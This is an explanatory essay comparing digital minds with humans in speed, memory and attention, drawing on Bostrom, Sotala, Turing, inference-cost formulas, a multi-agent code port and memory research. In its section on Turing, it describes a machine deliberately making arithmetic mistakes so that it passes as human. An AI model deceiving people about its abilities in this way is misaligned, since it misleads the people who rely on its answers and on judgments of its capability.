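# Whether a machine intelligence would have inherent advantages over humans in speed, memory and attention

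## The claim and what is being compared

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software on a computer, whether engineers designed it, trained it on data or copied it from a living brain. Everyone in the debate agrees that computers already beat people at arithmetic and at storing text. They disagree about whether a digital mind that could reason about as well as a person would also think faster, remember more and stay on task better, merely because it ran on a computer. Advantages that come from digital hardware, whatever the design of the mind, are called inherent advantages. If inherent advantages exist and are large, a machine that only equals people in reasoning would still outdo them at most of the work they use reasoning for.

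Hendrycks (2023) wrote in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that computer hardware supplies "speed, memory, and focus that our brains cannot match". He inferred that once software can do a task at all, machines often become better at it than any human almost immediately. His example was the board game Go, where programs struggled to compete, then caught up and quickly pulled ahead. He also expected AIs to work without sleep or loss of willpower, and to read every book on a subject and remember it almost perfectly.

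### The argument, and an objection about levels

Set out in premises, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Many human errors come from slow neurons, forgetting, fatigue and wandering attention.
2. Intelligence does not require any of these.
3. A machine lacks them.
4. So a machine with reasoning ability equal to a person's would do better than the person.

Two minds have equal reasoning ability, in the sense used here, if they reach equally good conclusions when both are rested, have every relevant fact in view and can take as long as they like. The term cannot mean equal results on real tasks, because those results already reflect the person's lapses, and concluding that the machine does better would contradict the assumption of equality. The claim is about ordinary days, when the person is tired and has forgotten something. The person must also work unaided, since a notebook makes up for a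 good deal of forgetting.

Few people would deny that some human errors have these causes. It is less clear how many do, because errors also have other causes. A better memory would not help a doctor who follows a mistaken textbook, for example. People disagree more sharply about the other two premises.

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, observed that computer programs do repetitive work without boredom and carry out long tasks without the mistakes people make when they are distracted or their short-term memory overflows. He warned that these advantages need not carry over to what he called real AI, which he argued is no more a computer program than a human being is a cell. In his view, the complexity that matters is at a much higher level, so reasoning from computers to AIs would be like reasoning from amoebas to people.

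An upload is a brain copied into software. No uploads exist, but *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) considers how one would behave. The upload would get tired even though its processor would not, because a faithful copy of a brain reproduces tiredness and boredom along with everything else. Sotala reports two remedies suggested by Carl Shulman. One is to save a copy of the upload while it is fresh and swap it in whenever the running copy flags. The other is to edit the brain state to remove the effects of fatigue. Both are possible because the mind is software, but an upload would still get tired without one of them.

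### Turing's two kinds of error

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He considered the objection that machines cannot make mistakes, so an interrogator could set some sums and identify the machine by its accuracy. Turing replied that a machine built for the game would make mistakes on purpose. In one of his sample exchanges, a witness asked to add 34957 to 70764 pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low.

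He thought the belief came from confusing two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning happens when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine depart from its design. An error of conclusion is a false output from a machine that is working as designed. It can arise only when someone attaches a meaning to the output, for instance by reading it as an equation or an English sentence. A machine with no faults might type "0 = 1" repeatedly. More reasonably, it might draw general conclusions from observed cases, a method that must sometimes lead to false results however well the machine runs.

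The belief that machines never make mistakes is easy to understand from Turing's description of a digital computer. It has a store, which holds information and instructions, an executive unit, which performs single operations such as a multiplication, and a control, which makes sure that the machine obeys its instructions correctly and in the right order. Unless it breaks down, the control cannot skip a line the way a clerk working from a rule book can. Philosophers who discuss machines usually ignore breakdowns, and the abstract machines they have in mind are by definition incapable of errors of functioning, though what they print may still be false.

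Good hardware makes errors of functioning rare, but it does not prevent errors of conclusion. A tired clerk who miscopies a figure he can read perfectly well has made something like an error of functioning, because he has departed from a procedure he knows. When a modern chatbot gives a wrong figure, its circuits have normally carried out every step exactly, so the mistake is an error of conclusion. A machine can therefore produce work that looks careless even when the causes of human carelessness are absent.

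The distinction is harder to apply today because it assumes a design from which the machine can depart, and nobody designs the individual answers of a trained system. Turing wanted to admit machines whose builders cannot satisfactorily describe how they operate because the builders used a largely experimental method, and training is such a method. For a trained system, "working as designed" can mean little more than carrying out its calculations correctly.

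### Costs that any finite mind might pay

The premise that intelligence does not require slowness, forgetting or a narrow span of attention has critics. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) derives much of what people admire in human intelligence from limits on time, computation and communication. This includes rapid learning, the habit of breaking problems into parts and a culture that accumulates over generations. *Less is More* (2025) makes a similar argument about the brain. Tight energy constraints restrict both the rate at which neurons operate and working memory, the small amount of information a mind can hold and use at once. The brain copes by using efficient codes, an idea that goes back to Horace Barlow, and on this view limited capacity is better understood as a design principle than as a defect.

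*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), relays a related argument from N. Lawrence. He compares how much a mind can process internally with how fast it can take in and give out information. People process far more than they can communicate, so they have to form compact, abstract models of the world and of one another. A machine that could exchange information very fast might never need or acquire such models. Genewein and colleagues answer that AI systems trained on human data seem able to reason with human abstractions, but leave open whether that is enough.

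Finite minds have to take shortcuts, and shortcuts sometimes fail. Sotala accepts something like this for people, suggesting that some human biases may come from methods that do the best possible job with the computation available. A digital mind is finite too, so it would also need shortcuts, but not necessarily the same ones, and Sotala expects a mind with more computing power to rely on fewer of them. As a sign that limited computation causes some human bias, he cites the finding that people of higher general intelligence are less prone to overconfidence and hindsight bias. This is a correlation among people, so it only weakly supports a forecast about machines.

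The other claim is that limits produced human abilities in the first place. This may well be true, and it would be a reason to doubt that a mind built without such limits would develop the same abilities. But it does not show that a mind that already had those abilities would lose them if given more memory. Both claims also fit forgetting and selective attention more naturally than fatigue. Thinking with finite resources involves choosing what to remember and what to attend to, but it is much harder to see how fatigue would help a mind reason.

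### Four attempts to list the advantages

Yudkowsky listed the advantages of computer programs separately from those of minds. He also acknowledged human advantages: an enormous base of evolved complexity, some hundred trillion synapses working in parallel, neural hardware with built-in support for recognising patterns, and a long record as intelligences that work. He claimed four definite advantages for the computer programs of 2002, including the freedom from boredom and distraction already described. His example was the optimizing compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions and makes it more efficient. It outperforms humans because it is fast and never gets bored, although a human might still do better on a small stretch of time-critical code.

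His list for minds in general has ten entries, which he called only probable. It leaves out freedom from distraction and from memory overflow, which were on the earlier list. He kept boredom, but as an evolved trait that a mind able to rewrite itself could turn down, whereas he had earlier treated freedom from boredom as a fact about programs.

Sotala sorted the advantages of machine intelligence into four categories: hardware, self-improvement, co-operation and human handicaps. The last covers faulty rules of thumb, the tendency to model every other mind as human, and beliefs that people hold because they are socially useful. His survey added an account of what each advantage depends on. Hardware advantages depend on hardware continuing to improve, copying depends on having enough machines to run the copies, and nearly all the others depend on minds being easy to understand and modify. That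 last condition may fail. Sotala mentions that intelligent behaviour might arise from the interaction of many small parts in a way that no compact theory captures, which would make improving a mind slow.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten advantages of machine intelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. Five concern hardware and five concern software, and he gave figures for several of them. For example, neurons peak at about 200 Hz, while processors run at about 2 GHz. He wrote that comparing human working memory directly with a computer's RAM would be misleading, but he thought it clear that better hardware would make larger working memories possible. He also noted that minds could swap memories as files only if they stored them in a standard format, which the first uploaded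 minds would not do.

Fatigue shows that it matters how an advantage is classified. Bostrom put it under hardware, because brains tire after a few hours and microprocessors do not. Sotala put it under self-improvement, as a feature of a mind's motivation that somebody might alter or leave out. Bostrom is right about microprocessors, but the example of an upload favours Sotala's classification, because a human mind copied onto a computer could still tire even though the hardware does not.

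Genewein and colleagues wrote after language models had arrived, and their list is the most rigorous of the four. It contains six advantages, each of which must grow with more or better computing power in a way that biology cannot match. Much of the list follows from the fact that an AI has a complete description in code. Any sufficiently powerful computer can therefore run it, and its operators can pause it indefinitely or copy it exactly, memories included. The report also lists some disadvantages, such as digital computation possibly needing more energy than analog computation could in principle, and has a separate table of limits that apply even to a superintelligence. Attention, fatigue and care are not among the six advantages. Elsewhere the report lists continual learning, very long texts and robust planning as weak points of today's models, and at least the first two concern memory.

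| List | Speed, memory, attention and accuracy | Other entries |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, on programs | No boredom; no errors from distraction or memory overflow; fast sequences of simple steps | Full configurability by people |
| Yudkowsky, on minds in general | Fast sequential thought; hardware suited to exact calculation; room for added hardware | New senses; a blend of deliberate and automatic thought; introspection; merging of minds; freedom from outdated evolved traits; designs evolution never tried; recursive self-improvement |
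| Sotala | Faster sequential and parallel processing; more memory; no boredom or fatigue; fewer biases | Better algorithms; new mental modules; copying; perfect co-operation; better communication; transfer of skills |
| Bostrom | Faster elements; faster internal signals; more elements; larger storage; reliability and lifespan | Ease of editing; duplication; shared goals; memory sharing; new modules and algorithms |
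| Genewein and colleagues | Input and output speed; processing speed; working memory and memorization | Moving between computers; lossless copying; sharing of experience |

Most of these entries are forecasts based on general principles. Yudkowsky, Sotala and Bostrom had no language models like today's to check them against.

### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation arranged in layers, that has learned to predict text. It works in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The model turns each token into a row of numbers, passes these through its layers and produces a probability for every token that might come next. The software around it picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, so a long answer takes many rounds. Because of the randomness, the same question can get a right answer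 one time and a wrong one the next, even when nothing has malfunctioned.

Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that govern its calculation. At each position in a real text, the model gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and its penalty is −ln p. The penalty is about 0.69 if p is one in two and about 4.6 if p is one in a hundred. Training then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers usually add a further round of training that rewards useful or correct answers. After that, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

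An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. The model writes a command, a program runs it, and the result is added to the text the model uses to predict its next step.

Such a system can hold information in three places. The weights hold what it learned in training, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France. The context window holds the text the model can take into account at one time: the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents the user has supplied and the model's own output. If a user mentions that a meeting has moved to Thursday, that fact is only in the context window and is lost when the conversation ends unless something saves it. An external store, made up of files or databases, can keep last year's minutes word for word for as long as the disk lasts, but the model can use a passage only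 after a search has found it and copied it into the context window.

Only some of this resembles the store that Turing described. In his machine, every packet of information had a numbered position, and an instruction could retrieve exactly the number stored in position 6809. Files on a disk still work this way, but the fact about Paris is spread across many weights, which also contribute to many other facts.

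### Sorting advantages by origin

Calling an advantage inherent is a strong claim, because it means that every digital mind anyone could build would have it. Some advantages instead come from a design choice that one builder might make and another might not. Others belong to one kind of trained system and would disappear if engineers switched to a different kind. Comparing a language model with an uploaded human mind helps tell these apart, because the two share the same kind of hardware but have little else in common.

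Exact copying passes the test, because an upload and a language model are both files that a computer can duplicate. Freedom from fatigue fails it, because an upload would tire, so it is a design choice. Sotala remarks that the builder of a new mind might simply leave boredom out. Fast reading is a less obvious case. Genewein and colleagues list input speed as an advantage of digital intelligence, with the example that language models can take in several books in seconds. Language models can do this because they process the tokens of a supplied text largely in parallel. An upload would read line by line through an emulated human visual system, so its reading would speed up only as much as the computer could speed up the whole emulation.

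Memory can mean either the storage of a mind's state or the mind's own ability to recall. Storage is an inherent advantage of digital minds, because any computer can save the complete state of one and restore it without loss. This does not guarantee good recall. An upload might still be unable to think of a colleague's name, even though its saved file would preserve every emulated synapse exactly.

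## How much faster a machine could think

Speed has the most striking numbers of any advantage on the four lists. Bostrom compares a 2 GHz processor with a neuron that fires at most 200 times a second, a ratio of ten million to one. If thinking sped up by the same factor, a digital mind could do a year of human thinking in about three seconds. No existing system comes close to that speedup, partly because a single thought takes a very large number of clock cycles and partly because most tasks involve a good deal besides thinking.

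### Neurons and processors

The slowness of neurons matters most for work that must be done in series, where each step needs the result of the one before. A neuron firing at its peak rate sends a pulse every 5 milliseconds. If each step takes at least that long, 100 steps take at least half a second. In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom concludes that anything the brain does in under a second cannot use much more than a hundred steps in series, and perhaps only a few dozen. People can still recognise a face in that time because many neurons work at once on different parts of the problem.

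Some problems do not divide up this way. Extra helpers are of little use in a long calculation where each line uses the answer from the line above. Bostrom points out that many of the most important algorithms in computer science are hard to divide. He expects large gains from a mind that combines the brain's parallel recognition of patterns with fast step-by-step work.

Signals also travel faster in machines. Axons, the fibres that connect neurons, carry pulses at 120 metres a second or less, while electronic processors can exchange signals optically at up to 300 million metres a second. Bostrom used these speeds to calculate how large a brain could be and still act as a single unit. If a signal has to get from any point to any other and back within 10 milliseconds, it has 5 milliseconds each way, and at 120 metres a second it covers 0.6 metres. A sphere 0.6 metres across has a volume of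 about 0.11 cubic metres, around eighty times that of a human brain.

Bostrom gives 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres for the electronic system, about the size of a dwarf planet. The same calculation at the full speed of light gives a sphere 1,500 kilometres across, with roughly three times the volume. His figure fits signals travelling at about 70% of the speed of light, close to their speed in optical fibre.

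Communication delays would slow a mind that filled such a sphere, however. A 2 GHz processor goes through 20 million clock cycles during a 10-millisecond round trip. The faster the parts of a machine run, the larger the share of their time they spend waiting for one another, and this already limits language models.

### From clock speed to tokens

A tick of a processor's clock is roughly the time it takes to do one simple operation, such as an addition. How fast a mind thinks depends on how many operations each thought needs and how many the hardware can do at once. For language models, this speed can be calculated fairly exactly, and Erdil (2025) did so for several of them in *Inference economics of language models*.

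A language model does about two operations per weight to produce one token. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion weights, so each token takes about 140 billion operations. A single processor that did one operation per tick at 2 GHz would need 70 seconds for each token, and a sentence of 20 tokens would take over 23 minutes. The chips that run language models avoid this delay by doing a huge number of operations at once, so they rely on parallel work as the brain does.

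Once the arithmetic is fast enough, the main delay comes from memory. The chip has to read the model's weights from memory each time it produces a token. Erdil writes the time per token, in the simplest case, as the larger of two quantities:

time per token = max( pN/B , 2Nb/C )

Here N is the number of weights, p the number of bytes per weight, B the number of bytes the chip can read per second, b the number of requests it handles together, and C the number of operations it can do per second. At two bytes each, 70 billion weights take up 140 billion bytes. A chip that could hold them all and read 3.5 trillion bytes a second would need 40 milliseconds to read them, so it could not produce more than 25 tokens a second for any one user, however fast its arithmetic was.

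Each time a chip reads a weight, it can apply it to many requests. An operator can therefore add users without slowing anyone down, until the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. This makes it much easier to run many conversations at a moderate speed than one conversation very fast.

The obvious remedy is to spread the weights over several chips, so that each has fewer to read. But the chips then have to exchange partial results several times in every layer of the network, and these exchanges take longer as the number of chips grows. For G chips, Erdil's approximation is:

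time per token = 2Lrt(√G − 1) + pN/(GB)

L is the number of layers, r the number of exchanges per layer and t the time for a signal to pass from one chip to the next. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers, and Erdil takes r as 4 and t as about a millionth of a second. With the same chips as before, the formula gives 25 tokens a second on one chip and about 240 on 25 chips. On 100 chips the speed falls to about 160, because the extra exchanges add more time than the extra reading capacity saves. Beyond a certain point, an operator cannot make the model faster by buying more chips of the same kind.

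The crude formula roughly matches what companies achieved. In 2024 the fastest commercial service using Nvidia's chips produced about 150 tokens a second from Llama 3 70B, a later model of the same size, and about 400 from a version with 8 billion weights. Different hardware changes the limit. Groq, for example, builds chips with a faster type of memory but very little of it. Even so, an ordinary language model has to finish one token before starting the next.

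*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a large programming job in which up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude worked as agents for 11 days. Together they produced 690 million tokens, an average of about 726 a second, or about 11 a second each if all 64 ran throughout. That average includes time the agents spent waiting for other programs, so the model must have been faster while it was writing.

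### Human speeds, and the estimate of 10 bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) collects measurements of how fast people take in and give out information. The measurements are in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister calculate the information from how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, counting only differences that matter to the task.

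An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is 10 bits a second. Striking a key a little harder adds no information, because the text comes out the same. The recommended speed for narrating a presentation, 160 words a minute, comes to 13 bits a second.

Slow fingers and tongues do not seem to explain these low figures. In blindfolded speedcubing, a contestant studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so specifying one takes 65 bits. A record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second for perception alone. Zheng and Meister estimate the throughput of human behaviour in general at about 10 bits a second, while the senses gather around a billion bits a second.

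The figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The paper's table gives 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. It also gives 39 for speech, from a study of 17 languages, which is three times the paper's estimate for narration. Under the conversion the paper uses for typing, the reading rate is roughly 340 to 540 words a minute.

These speeds can be set beside those of language models by using the common rule of thumb that a token of English is about three quarters of a word:

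| Activity | Words a minute |
|---|---|
| Advanced typing | 120 |
| Narration | 160 |
| Reading | about 340–540 |
| One agent in Sumner's project (2026), average including waits | about 500 |
| Llama 3 70B on the fastest Nvidia-based service of 2024 | about 6,750 |

The agent's figure is a rough equivalent, since most of its output was computer code. The machine is roughly three to forty times as fast as a human speaker, whereas comparing neurons with processors suggested it would be ten million times as fast.

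A model that produces text quickly can still be slow to reach an answer, because many current models write out pages of working before they reply. At 150 tokens a second, a model that needs 10,000 tokens of working takes more than a minute, so a person who sees the solution at once will finish first.

Several neuroscientists accept the figure of 10 bits a second, at least for deliberate tasks. Anthony Zador, who took no part in the study, told Scientific American that the limit is roughly the pace of casual typing or conversation. Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", but said that unconscious processes such as walking might show much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, 2025, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*).

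Paradromics, which develops brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the matter, estimates the information in a person's posture at about 465 bits a second. It counts 14 groups of joints, each with 10 possible positions, and records them 10 times a second. Each position takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. But the calculation treats every position as unpredictable. A walker's posture is easy to predict from the posture a tenth of a second earlier, so the true figure must be lower. The two estimates also measure different things. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that Zheng and Meister's rate covers only information that changes the outcome of a task, which leaves out most of what the muscles do.

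Their paper estimates that a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person. Since the brain has billions of neurons, slow neurons cannot fully explain slow behaviour. Meister told Scientific American that the puzzle would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, and that almost nothing is known about why they cannot. An operator with enough computers, however, can run 1,000 copies of a digital mind at once.

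### Whether speed is an inherent advantage

An upload would need a computer powerful enough to emulate a brain. Sotala cites an estimate by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom that running an upload at normal human speed would most likely take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ operations a second. On a computer capable of 10¹⁸, the upload would run at human speed if the lowest figure were right, but if the highest were right, each second of its thought would take ten million seconds, or nearly four months.

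A digital mind is not necessarily faster than a person, but operators can speed it up by moving it to hardware that carries out its steps faster, which nobody can do for a brain. Sotala notes that even a mind running 10% faster than a person would gain more than a month every year, and that this would matter especially for decisions under time pressure.

### Waiting for the rest of the task

A chemist has to wait for a reaction to finish, and thinking faster does not make it finish sooner. Amdahl's law gives the effect of such waits on a whole project. Gene Amdahl put it forward in 1967 for programs that divide part of their work among several processors, and Sotala applied it to digital minds. If f is the fraction of the original time that can be speeded up, and n is the factor by which it speeds up, then:

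speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

A project might last 100 days, with 90 spent thinking and 10 spent waiting for experiments, deliveries or other people. A mind that thinks 1,000 times faster does the thinking in a little over two hours, but it still waits 10 days. The formula gives 1/(0.1 + 0.0009), so the whole project goes 9.9 times faster. Thinking a million times faster would save only about two more hours. If waiting took up half the original time, the project would go less than twice as fast, however fast the mind could think.

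The law applies to a scenario that Sotala calls a speed explosion, in which digital researchers design faster computers, run on them, and so design each new generation in less time than the last. Sotala adds that this could continue only until it met some bottleneck, such as the time needed to build the computers. If a new generation took a year to design and a year to build, instant design would only double the pace.

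John Gustafson replied to Amdahl in 1988 that people with more computing power usually take on larger problems. The part of the work that can be divided grows with the problem, while the rest stays about the same size. In the example, the fast mind could keep to the original schedule of 100 days and spend 90 of them thinking, which would give it time for as much thought as a person could do in 90,000 days, or nearly 250 years. The extra thought might make the result far better.

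Amdahl's law is used to calculate how soon a fixed task will be done, while Gustafson's reply is used to calculate how much a mind can do in a fixed time. Gustafson's calculation is most useful where more thinking keeps improving the result. A mathematician might use the extra centuries well, but a chemist who had already drawn every conclusion from the last experiment would gain little until the next one produced new data. Neither calculation accounts for the possibility that better thinking would shorten the wait, for example by finding one experiment that could replace five.

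### Porting Bun in 11 days

In Sumner's project, a machine could do most of the checking as well as the writing. Sumner created Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, and wanted to port its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rules out many common memory errors. He estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would need about a year.

He spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in one language should map to the other, and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning.

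According to Sumner's hourly log, the agents committed about 758,000 lines in the first nine hours, but none of the code worked yet. They spent most of the remaining time fixing about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failures on Bun's own tests. Two days after the first full run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner made the new code the main version on 14 May 2026, once it passed every test on all six platforms.

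Waiting also slowed the agents. Sumner had left the disk on a slow setting, and one slow search could freeze all reading and writing for minutes. Some tests took over a minute. Agents sharing a copy of the code also interfered with one another's work, so he banned slow commands and most uses of version control, and had the compiler run only at the start of each round.

The port was about 33 times faster in calendar time than Sumner's estimate for the engineers. Three engineers work about 6,000 hours in a year. If 64 agents ran day and night for 11 days, they used almost 17,000 hours between them, much of it spent reviewing or waiting. On these rough figures, the gain came from running many agents around the clock and had little to do with the speed of any single agent.

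The job was also unusually well suited to agents. Bun's tests contain over a million checks and are written in TypeScript, so they worked just as well on the Rust version. Willison (2026) called this "a crucial enabling factor". An agent could find out whether its code worked without asking anyone, which is not possible when the customer has yet to decide what the program should do.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and whose unreleased model he was using, so he has an interest in the result. He does report that the port introduced 19 known faults that the old version did not have, all of which the team has fixed. When he wrote on 8 July, nearly eight weeks after the merge, the first official Rust version was still available only as a preview, although Anthropic's own coding tool had been using the port since June. The team had spent part of that time on security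 reviews and further automatic testing. The port took 11 days, but preparing it for general release took at least five times as long, partly because the team was also making other improvements.

### When people have to check the work

Most software teams still have people approve changes, so the human share of the work can limit how fast it gets done. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for each engineer to merge twice as many pull requests within a year. Pull requests are sets of changes that a programmer submits for review before they join the main code. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

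The company reached the target, but only in the tenth month. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI tools, relative to other developers in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept rising with use, to about 1.46 times the earlier level on their preferred estimate. Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The company also didn't limit spending on AI tools, so its results are closer to an upper bound than to an average.

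The agents in the Bun port could write hundreds of thousands of lines in a morning and an afternoon, yet developers with the same kind of tools took ten months to double their output. This is partly because people still had to decide what to build and review the code. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

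He and colleagues also compared pull requests labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision and about 22% longer overall. They took only about 3% less time to get from the first saved change to submission. The 3% figure probably understates how much AI helps with writing code, because a developer may have an agent write most of it before saving anything.

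Before the target, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written comments from a person took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold rose to a peak of about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up by sending a smaller share of its changes through that kind of review, rather than simply by reviewing faster. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%.

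Whether this was a real gain in speed depends on how many faults the human reviewers had been catching. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes did not lead to unusually many repairs in the following two weeks. These results are evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but they would miss faults that take longer to appear. Evidence on whether AI-written code needs more correction during review is mixed. He et al. found no increase in rounds of review, whereas *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds than human-written code.

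At the company that He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled.

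## What a machine keeps in memory and what it loses

Hendrycks forecasts that AIs would read every book on a subject and remember it almost perfectly. To do this, an AI would have to retain what it read accurately and keep adding to that knowledge, which takes more than storage space. People learn all their lives but forget much of what they learn. A language model can have access to a word-for-word copy of a whole library without learning anything lasting from using it.

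### How people forget

In 1880 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus completed the first rigorous experiments on forgetting, with himself as the only subject. He wanted material of even difficulty, so he used nonsense syllables and learned them in rows of thirteen until he could recite each row. Later he learned the same rows again and worked out how much time the first learning had saved him:

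savings = (first learning time − relearning time) / first learning time

If a list takes 20 minutes to learn and 15 minutes to relearn, the savings are 25%. The measure can detect traces of memory even when the person can't recall anything.

Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, repeated the experiment, with Dros spending about 70 hours learning and relearning lists of 104 syllables. They compared his results with those of Ebbinghaus and of Mack and Seitz, the two subjects of an earlier German replication:

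| Time since learning | Ebbinghaus | Mack | Seitz | Dros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58% | 54% | 44% | 47% |
| 1 hour | 44% | 43% | 33% | 37% |
| 1 day | 34% | 32% | 27% | 32% |
| 6 days | 25% | 31% | 21% | 17% |
| 31 days | 21% | 26% | 20% | 4% |

All four men lost more in the first hour than in the rest of the month. Dros's low figure at 31 days may come from the schedule, because he learned all the lists for that interval close together at the start. The time he needed to learn each new list also rose by about 2.7 seconds per day, either from fatigue or because the old syllables interfered with the new ones.

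People remember meaningful material longer. The American Federation of Teachers' column *Ask the Cognitive Scientist* explains that students who learn more of a subject also remember more of it, even 10 or 15 years later. But people who remember something well rarely remember it exactly. They quickly forget the wording of a sentence while keeping its meaning.

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied such changes in his book *Remembering* (1932). He asked English readers to retell an unfamiliar Native American story from memory, in some cases several times over months. They shortened it and replaced details that made little sense to them with familiar ones, turning canoes into boats, for example. Bartlett concluded that people partly rebuild a memory each time, using what they already know about how such things usually go. Murre and Dros report that attempts to replicate his study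 failed until 1999, when Bergman and Roediger reproduced his basic findings. The earlier attempts may have failed because Bartlett had not published his exact instructions.

Remembering an event can change a person's memory of it. *Inf1-CG Memory 3* (Alcorn and Thompson, 2010), lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh, lists this among the differences between recalling an event and opening a file on a hard drive. A person who has told a story many times may be recalling the last time they told it as much as the event.

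### Landauer's billion bits

In *How Much Do People Remember?*, Landauer (1986) estimated that an adult's long-term memory contains about a billion bits of learned information, or 125 megabytes. He based the estimate on what people could show they remembered rather than on a guess at the capacity of the brain's hardware.

*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes the main method Landauer used to estimate how much people remember. He collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes or days later. In many of them, he could correct for sensible guessing by comparing their scores with those of people who had never met the material. He converted the difference into bits and divided by the study time, which gave close to two bits a second for every kind of material. Someone awake for 16 hours a day has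 about 1.5 billion waking seconds in 70 years, so this rate would give about 2.9 billion bits. Landauer also made estimates that allowed for forgetting, and others based on how much information people need for what they can do. The results clustered around a billion bits.

Scores on picture memory tests can be converted into a number of bits. In 1970 Lionel Standing and two colleagues showed people 2,560 photographs once each, for 5 or 10 seconds. When people were then shown pairs of one old and one new photograph, they picked the old one about 90% of the time. According to *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019), Landauer treated such results as if memory gave each picture a random code. Under that assumption, a person has to guess only when a new picture's code happens to match one already in memory.

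Half of those guesses are wrong, so errors on 10% of pairs mean that 20% of the new pictures matched an old code. If 2,560 random codes cover 20% of the possibilities, there are about 11,500 possible codes, and specifying one of them takes about 13.5 bits. This is within the 10 to 14 bits per item that Mollica and Piantadosi attribute to Landauer. All the photographs together take about 34,500 bits. People viewed them for 12,800 to 25,600 seconds in total, so they stored 1.3 to 2.7 bits a second.

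Even exceptional memorisers are not enormously faster than ordinary people. In 2019 the Mongolian memory champion Munkhshur Narmandakh set a record by reciting 1,467 ones and zeros after studying them for five minutes, a rate that The New York Times (2024) gives as 4.9 bits a second.

Merkle considers Landauer's total accurate only to within a factor of about ten, and the total leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. Estimates based on the brain's 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synapses are at least ten thousand times higher, but they assume that every synapse stores separate information, and Merkle points out that the brain is highly redundant. Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts flexibly because they have far more hardware than the facts require. His billion bits are therefore an estimate of what people have learned and can use, which may be well below what a brain could hold. In the passage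 that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom doubts whether anyone fills their long-term memory in an ordinary lifetime, because people take in information so slowly.

### Files and context windows

A cheap memory card holds far more than 125 megabytes, and it holds every bit exactly. A file unopened for 20 years is as accurate as on the day someone saved it, if the disk still works or a backup exists. Software can confirm this by calculating a short number from the file's contents and comparing it with the one calculated when the file was saved. External storage therefore has no forgetting curve, but it contains only what a person or program has written to it. If an agent saves a summary of a meeting, the remarks it left out are lost unless someone kept a transcript.

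The context window also holds exact text. Halfway through a conversation about a contract, a model can still quote a clause from the first page, because the tokens of that clause are still part of its input. Models make mistakes with long texts, but not because the stored text degrades.

But the window has a fixed size, and a long job can fill it. The software then has to drop the oldest text or replace it with a summary, which, much like a person's memory, keeps the gist but loses the wording. The window also lasts only as long as the conversation, so a user who spends an afternoon explaining how her company works may have to explain it again the next day.

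### How much the weights hold

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how much information a model's weights can store. They first had to separate memory from skill, because a model that gives the correct value of 2¹⁰⁰ may have seen the number in training or may be able to multiply. They therefore trained models on random tokens, which contain no patterns and so can only be predicted by memorising them.

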